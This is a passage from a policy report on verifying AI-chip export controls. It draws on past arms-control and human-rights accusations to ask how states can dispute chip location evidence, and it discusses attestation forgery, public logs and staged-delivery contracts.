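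Publicity may even have delayed the settlement. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the radar had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to get an admission that the Soviets were determined not to make.

### The 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The evidence that Russia had broken it came from two sets of flight tests. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile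 launcher, which the treaty also allowed. Detecting the violation required knowing that both sets of tests used the same missile.

This evidence was much harder to share than a photograph of a radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts that American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and announced a violation in July 2014, but published no evidence and did not name the missile. Some European governments found the case unconvincing, and the United States needed more than three years to persuade its NATO allies, according to the Arms Control Association's *The INF Treaty*. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Russia, Germany, and the INF* notes that the German government did not comment on the finding.

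Independent confirmation helped. In late 2018 the Dutch government said it had established the violation for itself, and German intelligence called the American evidence convincing, according to the specialist website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018). On 4 December NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in violation, in a statement published by the UK government (*NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*).

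Russia's denials changed as the evidence came out. It acknowledged the missile only after Washington published its name in late 2017, then claimed it had flown no farther than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and the press. American officials did not attend, and pointed out that seeing the canister could not establish how far the missile flew.

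The United States had meanwhile tried to resolve the dispute through a treaty commission, which met in 2016 and 2017 without success. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced research on an American equivalent of the missile and economic measures against organisations that had helped make the Russian one. It promised to end both if Russia complied. Russia did not, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

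PONARS Eurasia's *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Resolve the INF Treaty Crisis* warned that, without clear public evidence, severe retaliation could give Russia an excuse to abandon a treaty it already disliked. President Vladimir Putin had questioned the treaty as early as 2007, partly because it did not bind countries such as China. The European Leadership Network (2018) argued that Russia was mainly reacting to growing missile threats on all its flanks. Krepon's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that Russian generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given away. If either explanation is right, ending the treaty did little to punish Russia.

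Ukrainian officials say that Russia fired the 9M729 missile at Ukraine twice in 2022 and 23 times between August and October 2025, and prosecutors say that one flew more than 1,200 kilometres, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Russia also ended a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, which it had announced after the treaty collapsed.

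The exposure did not get any missiles removed, but it was still of some use. It kept the United States from unknowingly observing a limit alone, and NATO's agreement meant that most allies blamed Russia for the treaty's end.

### North Korea's plutonium

In 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of its nuclear material and declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium only once. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and the chemistry indicated that North Korea had done so more than once. They couldn't tell how much plutonium it had left out, but they knew that its declaration was wrong.

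In early 1993 the agency asked to inspect two more sites, and North Korea responded by announcing it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later suspended the withdrawal. The crisis ended with the Agreed Framework of October 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a less dangerous type, which an international consortium was to build.

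According to Roberts, the American negotiator credited sanctions, but the offer of fuel and reactors could account for much of the result. So could fear of war, since American officials had considered bombing the nuclear site. Former President Jimmy Carter's visit in June 1994 also gave the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, a way to back down without appearing to yield to inspectors. It's hard to separate these influences in a single case.

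The agreement mostly dealt with future production. North Korea did not have to account fully for its earlier plutonium until the reactor project was well advanced, and the project never got that far. The deal broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a separate uranium programme. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The freeze of about eight years was valuable, but North Korea kept the plutonium it had made before it was caught.

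### China's military hackers

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies in the nuclear, steel and solar industries. China called the charges fabricated, pulled out of a joint working group on cyber issues and did not hand over the officers. But in September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies.

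Here the indictment may have mattered less than the later threat of sanctions and Xi's coming visit to Washington. In the weeks before the visit, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had benefited from such thefts. Those companies had foreign business to lose, and Xi wanted a successful summit. Obama could also offer to hold back the sanctions in return for a pledge.

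The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that it had detected far fewer successful intrusions by groups based in China. The decline had started around mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. That timing fits the indictment, but it also fits Xi's campaign against corruption and his efforts to tighten control of the military, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. FireEye also noted that some of the remaining groups had become more careful, so it may have missed some of their intrusions and overstated the decline.

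By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. That December, prosecutors charged two men who they said were linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long campaign against technology companies.

More recent cases suggest that public attribution helps victims more than it restrains hackers. In May 2023 the United States and four allies publicly blamed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, for intrusions into American infrastructure, and described how the group avoided detection. In February 2024 they reported that it had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Network operators could use the published details to look for intruders, and the FBI removed malware from hundreds of hijacked routers. The FBI was acting on routers inside the United States, but an outsider can't log in to a data centre in Shenzhen and remove the new operator.

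The number of attacks that public attribution prevents is hard to measure. Governments choose which attacks to publicise, often the most serious ones by the most determined attackers, and outsiders never learn of the attacks that other governments called off. Attacks that continue after an accusation might still have been worse without it.

### What the human-rights studies found

Human-rights campaigners have publicised so many abuses that researchers can compare what happened across hundreds of country-years. Hafner-Burton's 2008 article *Sticks and Stones* studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She tracked criticism from three sources: Amnesty International publications, articles in Newsweek and The Economist, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. Each year, she scored each country from 0 to 3 by how many of these sources criticised it.

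She then looked at two measures of abuse one year later. The first covered what she calls political terror, such as killings and torture, on a scale from 0 to 8. The second covered violations of political rights, such as unfair elections, on a scale from 0 to 6. Her comparison allowed for each country's earlier abuses, wealth, population, wars and form of government.

In the main results, criticism from more sources had no statistically reliable association with either measure. With terror split into its parts, each additional source of criticism was associated with a rise of 0.047 in torture and 0.029 in disappearances, both on scales from 0 to 2. These increases are small but statistically significant. Political-rights violations were about 0.07 points lower three and five years after criticism. Neither democracies nor countries that had signed the relevant treaties responded better than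 other governments.

Hafner-Burton suggests two reasons for the contrast. A government may be able to pass an election law but unable to control every police station. Or it may make a visible reform, such as holding an election, and then cancel its effect through violence against the opposition. Similarly, a host accused in version A of the invented case could return 1,000 of the 10,000 missing chips on camera, then let the prohibited user work remotely on the chips still in Kuala Lumpur.

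The study can't prove that criticism caused the changes, because organisations choose whom to criticise. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst score for terror, but only three of them were among Amnesty's ten main targets, which also included the United Kingdom and the United States. Campaigners may also speak up when they expect abuses, in which case the criticism would precede the abuse without causing it.

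Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this by using facts that help predict which countries attract criticism, such as the size of their armed forces. After this correction, criticism was still associated with better political rights, but only with borderline statistical significance, and the estimate for terror was too imprecise to be useful. The correction is valid only if the size of a country's armed forces affects abuse solely through the criticism it attracts, which seems doubtful.

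Later research has examined who does the criticising. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* describes a study of about 130 states between 1992 and 2004, using some 1,300 country-year observations. Criticism by human-rights groups helped when other governments or organisations joined in, or when the target country had many such groups of its own. Schoner's *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* (2023) similarly proposes that UN rulings on individual complaints can improve rights in repressive countries if local organisations publicise them. Evidence on the diverted chips might therefore have more effect if Malaysian journalists and opposition politicians took it up. In a country that censors such people, they mostly could not do this.

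How a state responds to criticism also depends on its relationship with the critic. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments make recommendations about one another's human-rights records. They found that governments were harsher to rivals than to friends, but were more willing to accept a recommendation from a friend than a similar one from a rival.

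Criticism from a rival can make matters worse. An essay in Public Seminar recalls that in 2014 Senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China responded by suggesting "Snowden Street" for the American embassy's address in Beijing, after Edward Snowden, who had leaked American surveillance secrets. The dispute became a contest between the two countries, and Liu stayed in prison.

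Snyder (2019), reviewing this literature, calls the findings mixed and says they offer "at best tenuous support" for a strategy based on shaming. That seems fair for human rights. The results apply only partly to chips, because the critics in these studies could mostly only criticise, while the United States also controls the sale of chips that the accused may want to buy.

### When publicity encourages other violators

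Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing a violation shows other countries that the rule is weaker than they thought. A country that had complied because it expected others to do the same may then decide to cheat too. Carnegie and Carson apply this to nuclear proliferation, where a neighbour's secret weapons programme is both a threat and a bad example, and where governments have sometimes kept quiet about violations they had discovered.

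A hypothetical reseller in Southeast Asia shows how this could work with chips. He believes one in ten of his competitors diverts chips to China, and he would join them if he thought more than one in four did, because honest sellers would then lose too much business. Officials then publish good evidence that the true figure is one in three, but punish nobody. He now has two reasons to start smuggling, since many of his competitors are doing it and going unpunished. If officials had also made arrests, he might well have stayed honest.

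Publicity could also have the opposite effect. If the reseller had assumed that half his competitors were cheating, he would be reassured to learn that only one in three were. Attestation is more useful here than most intelligence because it also produces evidence of compliance. A government that announces 10,000 missing chips could add, if true, that 98% of licensed chips were still reporting from near their approved sites.

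The historical cases give the argument limited support. No other country copied the Soviet Union after the Krasnoyarsk accusation, because hardly any could have built such a radar. After the 9M729 accusation, the United States left the treaty, and several European governments are now seeking long-range weapons of their own. But the war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection explain the European decisions at least as well as the exposure of Russia's cheating does.

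Carnegie and Carson's argument is strongest where many parties could easily copy the violation and a penalty is unlikely. Chip smuggling fits that description better than radar building does, so officials have reason to settle on a response before they publish, or to raise the matter privately first. But if they keep the violation secret, a freight company that hasn't heard about a suspect buyer may go on shipping chips to it.

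### What carries over to AI chips

The Soviet Union, North Korea and China all wanted something that the accuser could grant or withhold. Russia apparently wanted nothing from its accuser enough to give up the 9M729. The Kuala Lumpur operator is like the first three states if it needs more chips from Nvidia, and so is a Malaysian government that hopes for faster licences. A buyer in Shenzhen who can't get a licence anyway is closer to Russia's position, unless Washington offers to relax the rules in return for the missing chips. Buyers also depend less on foreign chips as their own country learns to make good substitutes.

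Diverted chips benefit a violator much sooner than the Krasnoyarsk radar did the Soviet Union, which got no use from it during six years of argument. In the model of the violator's choice, 10,000 diverted chips earn $25 million a month for three years, or $0.9 billion in total. If the response took 16 months, as in the hacking case, the violator would keep $400 million. If it took two years, as the North Korean deal did, the violator would keep $600 million. NATO needed 53 months to agree about the missile, and by then the violator would have had the entire gain for more than a year.

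Chip evidence could shorten some of these delays, because it's easier to share than intelligence on missile tests. The United States held back its evidence on the 9M729, and the intelligence office said that Russia had kept asking for more so it could learn how the United States had found out. A chip's signed reply reveals much less about secret methods, since everyone involved already knows that chips report. Other governments could check the signature and, if they had recorded the timing themselves, the distance too.

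The violation is still less visible than a radar the size of a tall building, because chips can be hidden in four warehouses and moved after a satellite has found them. The takeover in version B resembles the missile canister on its stand, because the equipment can be in full view while its forbidden use can't be photographed.

The accuser's stake in the dispute also affects whether others believe the accusation. The Reagan administration wanted missile defences, so sceptics had reason to distrust its claims about the radar. Krepon notes that prominent supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, publicly agreed that Moscow's explanation was not credible. The Dutch government's own finding lent similar support to the accusation about the missile. In a dispute over chips, the United States would be accusing its main competitor in AI, in an industry that American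 companies lead. Malaysia or Singapore has less reason to favour Washington, and either could run its own timing server near the licensed site. If that server also stopped getting fast replies from the 10,000 chips, other governments would not have to rely on Washington's word that the chips had gone.

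## Can the accused state discredit the evidence?

Suppose Malaysia's server gives the same result as Washington's, and one of the missing chips then sends a signed reply to the Hong Kong server in 3 milliseconds. The government accused of sheltering the chips still has four possible answers. It can claim that the accuser forged the reply, that somebody copied the chip's key, that the chip breaks no rule by being in Shenzhen, or that the accuser is hiding contrary evidence.

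A government can make more than one of these claims. Russia first denied having the 9M729 missile and later said its range was legal. Each claim needs a different reply, and better timing or stronger signatures would help with only some of them.

### What each claim would mean

China could claim that the reply is a forgery and that no chip in Shenzhen ever signed it. Its foreign ministry has already made a related charge. On 12 November 2026, spokeswoman Mao Ning said that Washington should "stop fabricating such 'spy' narratives", according to The Straits Times' *US using spy claims related to Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*. She was talking about an alleged plot against Nvidia's chief executive, but a spokesperson could easily say the same about a location report.

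The accused state can claim that somebody copied the chip's key, in which case the signature is valid but the chip may never have left Malaysia. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protection of this key the main security issue for location checks, so the state can cite respectable research in its defence. This claim is easier to test than a claim of forgery, because the operator can produce the chip for inspection. If a neutral engineer finds the original processor in Kuala Lumpur, and its physical fingerprint matches one recorded before export, the accusation about that chip fails. The claim is also less plausible for 10,000 chips than for one, unless a single flaw exposed all their keys.

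In the third claim, the state accepts the facts but disputes the rule. When Commerce announced its November rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. That objection doesn't depend on where any chip is. Similarly, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* notes that the American ban did not make buying or using the chips illegal in China.

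Sometimes the dispute is about which chips are allowed. American companies have approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). A photograph of Nvidia servers in Shanghai is therefore weak evidence of a violation. Attestation is much more useful because it can distinguish an H200 from a B300 and match the individual chip to its licence, but it can't settle whether China has to respect an American licence.

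The fourth claim is that Washington published its evidence selectively. It might have released the fast reply from Hong Kong and left out a later one that puts the same chip within 800 kilometres of Singapore. The conclusion could then be wrong even if every published signature was valid.

A government can also decline to engage. The day after her remarks about spying, Mao was asked about a Bloomberg report of Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre. She said she was not aware of the situation, according to *外媒称英伟达芯片出现在上海数据中心，外交部回应* (2026) on the Chinese news site iFeng.

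### Why a valid signature doesn't rule out forgery

Nvidia alone holds the secret root key behind the chips' certificates. Anyone who controls that key can create a new device key on an ordinary computer, certify that it belongs to one of the missing chips, and use the device key to sign a reply. A checker in Brussels would find nothing wrong with the signature. If the accuser also runs the timing server, it can fake the 3-millisecond reply time as well.

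Missed reports are even easier to fake. The accuser only has to delete the replies it received, or never send the challenges, and then announce that 10,000 chips have stopped responding.

Nvidia has little obvious reason to produce false smuggling reports. It has argued against export restrictions for years, and it plays down smuggling. When the security firm Lava found 32 restricted chips in China Telecom's network, Nvidia called diversion "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But a sceptic could reply that the American government might obtain the root key by court order or theft, or that Nvidia needs Washington's goodwill more than it did before the Megaspeed scandal.

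Under Bayes' rule, the weight of a report is its likelihood ratio, the chance of getting the report after a violation divided by the chance of getting it without one. Suspicion that the report is a lie lowers this ratio, because the denominator covers lies as well as honest mistakes. If an audience thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington would produce such a report even if no chips had moved, the ratio can't exceed 2, however reliable the chips are.

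All the inputs in the table are assumptions. The audience starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the chips were diverted, a probability of 20%. A real diversion would produce the report 90% of the time. In the last column, an independent source whose evidence has a weight of 6 supports the accusation.

| Suspicion of forgery | Weight of the report | Belief after the report | Belief after the second source |
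|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 82% | 96% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 53% | 87% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31% | 73% |

A report that persuades a trusting audience leaves a suspicious one only 31% confident that a diversion occurred. Technical improvements would barely raise that figure, which would reach only 33% even if a diversion were certain to produce a report. Ten thousand signatures would be almost no more convincing than one, since anyone able to forge the first could forge the rest.

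The second source helps a great deal, but only if the audience believes it is independent. Suppose it would confirm a real diversion 60% of the time and wrongly report one 10% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the weight of 6. A suspicious audience might see an even chance that whoever forged the first report also arranged the second. The chance of a false confirmation is then 55% instead of 10%, so the weight falls to about 1.1 and the audience's belief in the diversion rises only from 31% to 33%. Such an audience may find a report from a close American ally much less convincing than one from a government that often disagrees with Washington.

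### The H20 dispute

China and Nvidia have already argued publicly about what is inside a chip. The H20 is a less powerful processor that Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to get into a chip.

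When China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip, it said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. The regulator didn't name the experts, Tang (2025) noted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. It also cited American lawmakers who wanted location tracking in exported chips, and told Nvidia to submit "relevant proof materials", according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

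Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". It then published a blog post in English and Chinese, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* attributes to its chief security officer, David Reber. In the post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. Its main example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

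After the denial, People's Daily, the Communist Party newspaper, still demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. On 9 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state television, described how a backdoor might work. For example, the chip might shut down when some physical condition passed a threshold, or somebody might alter the firmware that starts it. ChinaTalk's *H20 Hate From Official China* describes these as backdoors that "could be" in the chip, so Yuyuan Tantian's article was about possible backdoors, not ones anyone had found. Three days later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing had been discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work.

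Neither side gave outsiders much evidence they could check. The regulator relied on unnamed experts, and Nvidia mostly offered assurances. It's also very hard to prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains no hidden function.

Nvidia's denial was narrower than it may have sounded. It ruled out remote access and control, but a chip can respond to a timing server without allowing either, so the denial didn't cover that kind of location check. The blog post also defended optional monitoring software that customers control. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software began as such a product, and The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes it as "customer-installed". CBS News reported that some foreign cloud providers must now use it. A compulsory program that everyone knows about isn't a backdoor, but Chinese officials can fairly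 say that they predicted tracking and that the software is no longer optional for some customers.

Beijing also said during the dispute that Nvidia's location technology is mature, so it would have trouble arguing that a location report is unreliable because the technology doesn't work. It could still claim that the report was forged, which an audience that remembers the H20 might find easier to believe.

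### Yellow rain

In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig said the US had physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies had used poisons made by fungi as weapons in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people fell ill and died. The first evidence was a leaf and twig from Cambodia, on which a laboratory in Minnesota had found the toxins. Moscow denied the accusation. United Nations experts couldn't get into the countries concerned and reached no firm conclusion.

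The most damaging challenge came from independent scientists. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, worked with bee and pollen specialists who found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen that bees had digested. In 1984 he and two colleagues travelled to Thailand, where wild honeybees released a shower of yellow droppings on them. British and American government laboratories also failed to find the toxins in most of the samples they tested.

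Most outside scientists came to reject the toxin claim, but the United States never formally withdrew it. Bee droppings explain the yellow spots but not the deaths that refugees reported, so some analysts still argue that chemical attacks of some kind took place.

A signed reply avoids one weakness of the yellow rain evidence. Those samples had passed through many hands before reaching a laboratory, and other laboratories mostly couldn't reproduce the first result. Anyone can recheck a stored signature and get the same answer. But missed reports can be misinterpreted, as the yellow spots were, because they may be real and still have an innocent cause. Investigators can guard against this by measuring how often chips miss reports in comparable data centres that nobody suspects.

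### Douma

On 7 April 2018, an attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France accused the Syrian government of using chemical weapons and bombed Syrian targets a week later. Syria and Russia said the attack was staged.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that oversees the global ban, didn't reach the site until two weeks after the attack. In March 2019 they reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon, but their mandate didn't allow them to say who.

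In an internal assessment leaked that May, OPCW engineer Ian Henderson argued that two gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. Later leaks included a complaint that managers had removed doubts from an early draft. Russia and Syria could now make the fourth claim, that investigators were hiding contrary evidence, and quote the investigators' own colleagues in support. In 2020 the OPCW stood by its report and replied that Henderson and a second dissenting inspector had not seen much of the evidence gathered later.

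In January 2023, a separate OPCW team that did have authority to name those responsible examined and rejected the staging theory. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. Syria and Russia rejected this finding too. After rebels overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, medics who had denied the attack told the news agency AFP that officials had pressured them to deny it.

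The second investigation answered the engineering argument in far more detail than the first, but it didn't change the accused governments' position. The medics spoke freely only after the government that had pressured them was gone. The OPCW would probably have limited the damage if it had published Henderson's assessment in 2019 together with its reasons for disagreeing. A body that investigates chip diversion could make it a rule to publish dissenting assessments this way, since engineers will sometimes disagree about what a 38-millisecond reply means.

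### Hardware that rivals could both trust

There would be less reason to suspect forgery if no single country controlled the hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor that checks the data going in and out. The design, called flexHEG, would use open-source hardware and software, so both Chinese and American engineers could examine them. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, it would wipe its secrets and permanently disable the chip.

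Publishing a chip's design does not prove that the factory followed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an open research problem. Random inspection would help against widespread cheating. If 1% of 20,000 chips had a hidden alteration, scanning 300 chips at random would reveal at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. But a forger might need only one altered chip, and the same inspection would have a 1.5% chance of finding it. A forger who had the root key would not need to alter any chips.

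The proposal therefore also divides control of the keys. The secure processor would accept new firmware only if a minimum number of authorised parties, such as three out of five, had signed it. A similar rule could apply to certificates, so that Nvidia couldn't alone create a new chip identity.

The minimum number of keyholders who must sign matters a lot. Suppose three parties hold keys and a suspicious audience thinks each has an independent 50% chance of joining a forgery. If all three must sign, the chance of a forgery falls from 50% to 12.5%, and belief after a report rises from 31% to 64%. If any two are enough, the chance of a forgery is still 50%, so belief stays at 31%. But requiring all three lets any one of them block a legitimate update, and one of them might be the accused state.

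FlexHEG should also reassure a host that worries about spying, the fear behind the H20 dispute, because the chip would send nothing to a regulator without the owner's permission and review. But this also lets an uncooperative host withhold the report. The design can tolerate this because it relies mainly on rules that operate inside the chip.

None of this would help quickly with the chips already in Kuala Lumpur. Petrie and colleagues expected the research to take several years and were unsure how secure the result would be. But Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Fitting it would require access to the data centre, so it would have to happen before the host stopped cooperating.

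### Public logs and neutral laboratories

A public log is much cheaper. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old record would change every later one, and organisations in several countries could keep copies. Similar logs already exist for website certificates. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and the major web browsers now expect certificates to appear in public logs.

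Nvidia could publicly log every chip's certificate at the factory. Everyone would then see if a second certificate for one of the Kuala Lumpur chips appeared a week before an accusation. A forger could still get around this, but would have to log spare identities years earlier.

Logs would also make it harder to lie about missed reports. If chips sent their replies to several logs, Washington could not pretend that the replies had never arrived. To protect customers' privacy, the logs could publish only hashes, with the replies themselves disclosed during a dispute. An accuser that had logged all its results could not omit inconvenient ones unnoticed. It could still refuse to reveal them, but others could draw conclusions from the refusal.

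A log proves that a record existed on a certain date, but not that the record was true. If Washington invented a reply in March and logged it that day, the log would prove only that the invented reply existed in March.

Neutral laboratories are most useful for testing the claim that somebody copied a key. They could buy identical chips, try to extract the keys, and publish how difficult it was. If a laboratory extracted one in a week, the accused state would have a serious defence. Laboratories could also test a chip recovered in a particular case, if everyone who handled it kept a record. But an international body can itself become the target of the dispute, as happened over Douma. It would help if both governments approved the laboratories and the test methods before either knew which result it would want.

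### Evidence that doesn't come from the chip

When the hardware is already in place, the best way to answer the forgery claim is with corroborating evidence. In version A of the invented case, the electricity meter in Kuala Lumpur is a good source of it. If the chips are H100-class, removing 10,000 of them should cut the building's power demand by roughly 10 megawatts. The Malaysian power company would have the record, and neither Nvidia nor the US government could alter it without help. However, the meter would not show where the chips went, and an operator could hide the drop by running other machines.

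Satellite images are also hard for one government to control, since companies in several countries sell them. An image of a new building with large cooling units would be consistent with the accusation, but it wouldn't show which chips are inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images and open-source information as supplements to stronger methods.

Beijing can't easily say that Washington forged Chinese procurement records. The business-intelligence firm WireScreen reviewed 3,800 such records from 2019 to 2025 and found about 500 cases in which Chinese military units sought Nvidia hardware. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 companies on Nvidia's list of Chinese partners had won bids to supply military-linked institutions on the American blacklist. The average contract was worth about $250,000.

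The Wire China warns that winning a bid does not prove delivery, and that not every deal clearly included Nvidia products. Authentic evidence may also have little bearing on a particular accusation. Chinese institutions would probably seek Nvidia chips whether or not anyone had moved 10,000 of them from Kuala Lumpur, so these records have a weight close to 1 in version A. The records would matter much more if a tender listed the serial numbers of the missing chips.

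Lava is an Israeli firm, so an audience can accept its discovery without relying on the American government. But its unsigned data came from Nvidia's monitoring software, so the discovery isn't fully independent of Nvidia.

Witness testimony doesn't depend on anyone's cryptographic keys. An employee who helped pack the crates could also say who gave the order, which inspectors can't learn from a chip. But the host state can pressure witnesses, as it did with the Douma medics, so a witness who has left the country is usually more credible than one who gives a statement with an official in the room.

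### The cost of revealing methods

The best corroboration may be secret. An intelligence agency might have a source inside the Shenzhen data centre or a hidden timing server nearby, and publishing the evidence could expose either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that national intelligence is harder for third parties to verify than other kinds of evidence.

Suppose the hidden server detects 40% of diversions, and revealing it would cut this to 10% because smugglers would start delaying their replies. If officials expect ten more diversions, they would expect to detect one of them instead of four. That loss may be justified to win support for a penalty in a very large case, but probably not to improve a press release that allies already believe.

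Officials can reduce the risk of exposing a secret source by showing the evidence privately to a few allied specialists, or by using the source to decide where to look and then publishing a commercial satellite picture. The second approach invites the accurate claim that officials are hiding something. If the picture alone is unconvincing, it may be better to admit that other evidence exists than to pretend that the picture started the investigation.

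Defending the chip can also reveal secrets. To show that nobody could have copied a key, Nvidia might have to explain how it protects the keys, which would help future attackers. An open design avoids this problem because its security doesn't depend on keeping the design secret.

### Who has to be persuaded?

The accused state can prevent a response without proving its innocence if it sustains enough doubt. How much doubt is enough depends on the audience.

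Allied governments can examine secret evidence and act before they are certain. A government that believed a violation was 31% likely might be justified in pausing new licences for the Kuala Lumpur site while engineers investigate. It might want to be at least 73% sure before freezing a company's assets.

A criminal court needs much more, because prosecutors have to prove a particular person's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and an 82% chance that chips moved is little evidence of who moved them. Defence lawyers can question Nvidia's engineers about the root key and may demand evidence that the government would rather keep secret. Commerce can add a company to the Entity List more easily, since its regulations require only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company acted against American interests.

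Most of the public will never check a signature. They will rely on people they already trust, who may be in different countries or political parties. A photograph of a Malaysian official beside empty racks may persuade more people than 10,000 valid signatures, although it is weaker evidence of where the chips went.

The accused government may already know the truth. If so, its leaders would learn from the evidence only how much outsiders know, and publishing too much could help them hide the next shipment. But in version A, the officials who speak for China may know nothing about a smuggler's warehouse in Shenzhen, and outsiders could approach them privately before they commit to a public denial.

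## Can consequences be fixed before a violation occurs?

A supplier can avoid much of the argument over evidence by agreeing with the operator, in a contract made before any chips ship, what will happen if the checks fail. If they do fail, the supplier doesn't have to persuade an ally or enter the host state, because it can respond mostly by stopping things it does at home.

The commitment is stronger if the penalty applies by default. A customer can lobby against a decision by Nvidia to stop a delivery, but it gains nothing by stalling if Nvidia ships only after the customer passes a check. The table gives one possible set of terms for the data centre in Kuala Lumpur.

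| Commitment | Trigger | Who decides | How an innocent operator appeals | How the supplier might back out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery in instalments | Too few delivered chips pass the check | An auditor, whose approval the next shipment needs | Repeats the check or admits an inspector | Accepts a weak excuse or gets a waiver |
| Deposit held abroad | A proven breach of contract | An arbitrator in a third country | Argues its case before the bank pays | Never claims the money |
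| Support and spare parts | A chip fails attestation or the operator is in breach | The manufacturer | Has each chip prove its identity and location | Quietly resumes service |
| Missed-report clause | A set number of chips stay silent past a deadline | A clock that both parties can read | Sends back chips that an arbitrator picks | Keeps extending the deadline |

### Four equal deliveries

Suppose the supplier ships the 20,000 licensed chips in four deliveries of 5,000, six months apart. Before it releases each later delivery, at least 90% of the chips already in Kuala Lumpur must send fast, signed replies to a nearby server. About one chip in 20 fails to reply on an ordinary day, so a 95% pass mark would fail an honest operator about half the time. The supplier also has to allow time for installation because, as IAPS points out, timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or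 in a warehouse.

If the operator sends the first two deliveries, 10,000 chips in total, to a buyer in Shenzhen and then fails the next check, the supplier withholds the remaining 10,000. The contract provides no way to recover the chips already sent, but a single shipment would have put all 20,000 at risk. Delivering in instalments therefore halves the possible loss, even if it deters nobody.

Whether they deter the operator depends on how much it would earn from the chips it has yet to receive. Suppose each chip earns the operator $60,000 over three years of lawful use, after the cost of the chip, and another $90,000 if it is diverted to Shenzhen. (The second figure matches the earlier model, in which diverting 10,000 chips earned $0.9 billion.) The table below assumes that the supplier always detects a diversion and that the operator faces no other penalty.

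| Deliveries received | Chips diverted | Chips withheld | Gain from diversion | Lawful profit lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 15,000 | $450 million | $900 million | −$450 million |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 | $900 million | $600 million | +$300 million |
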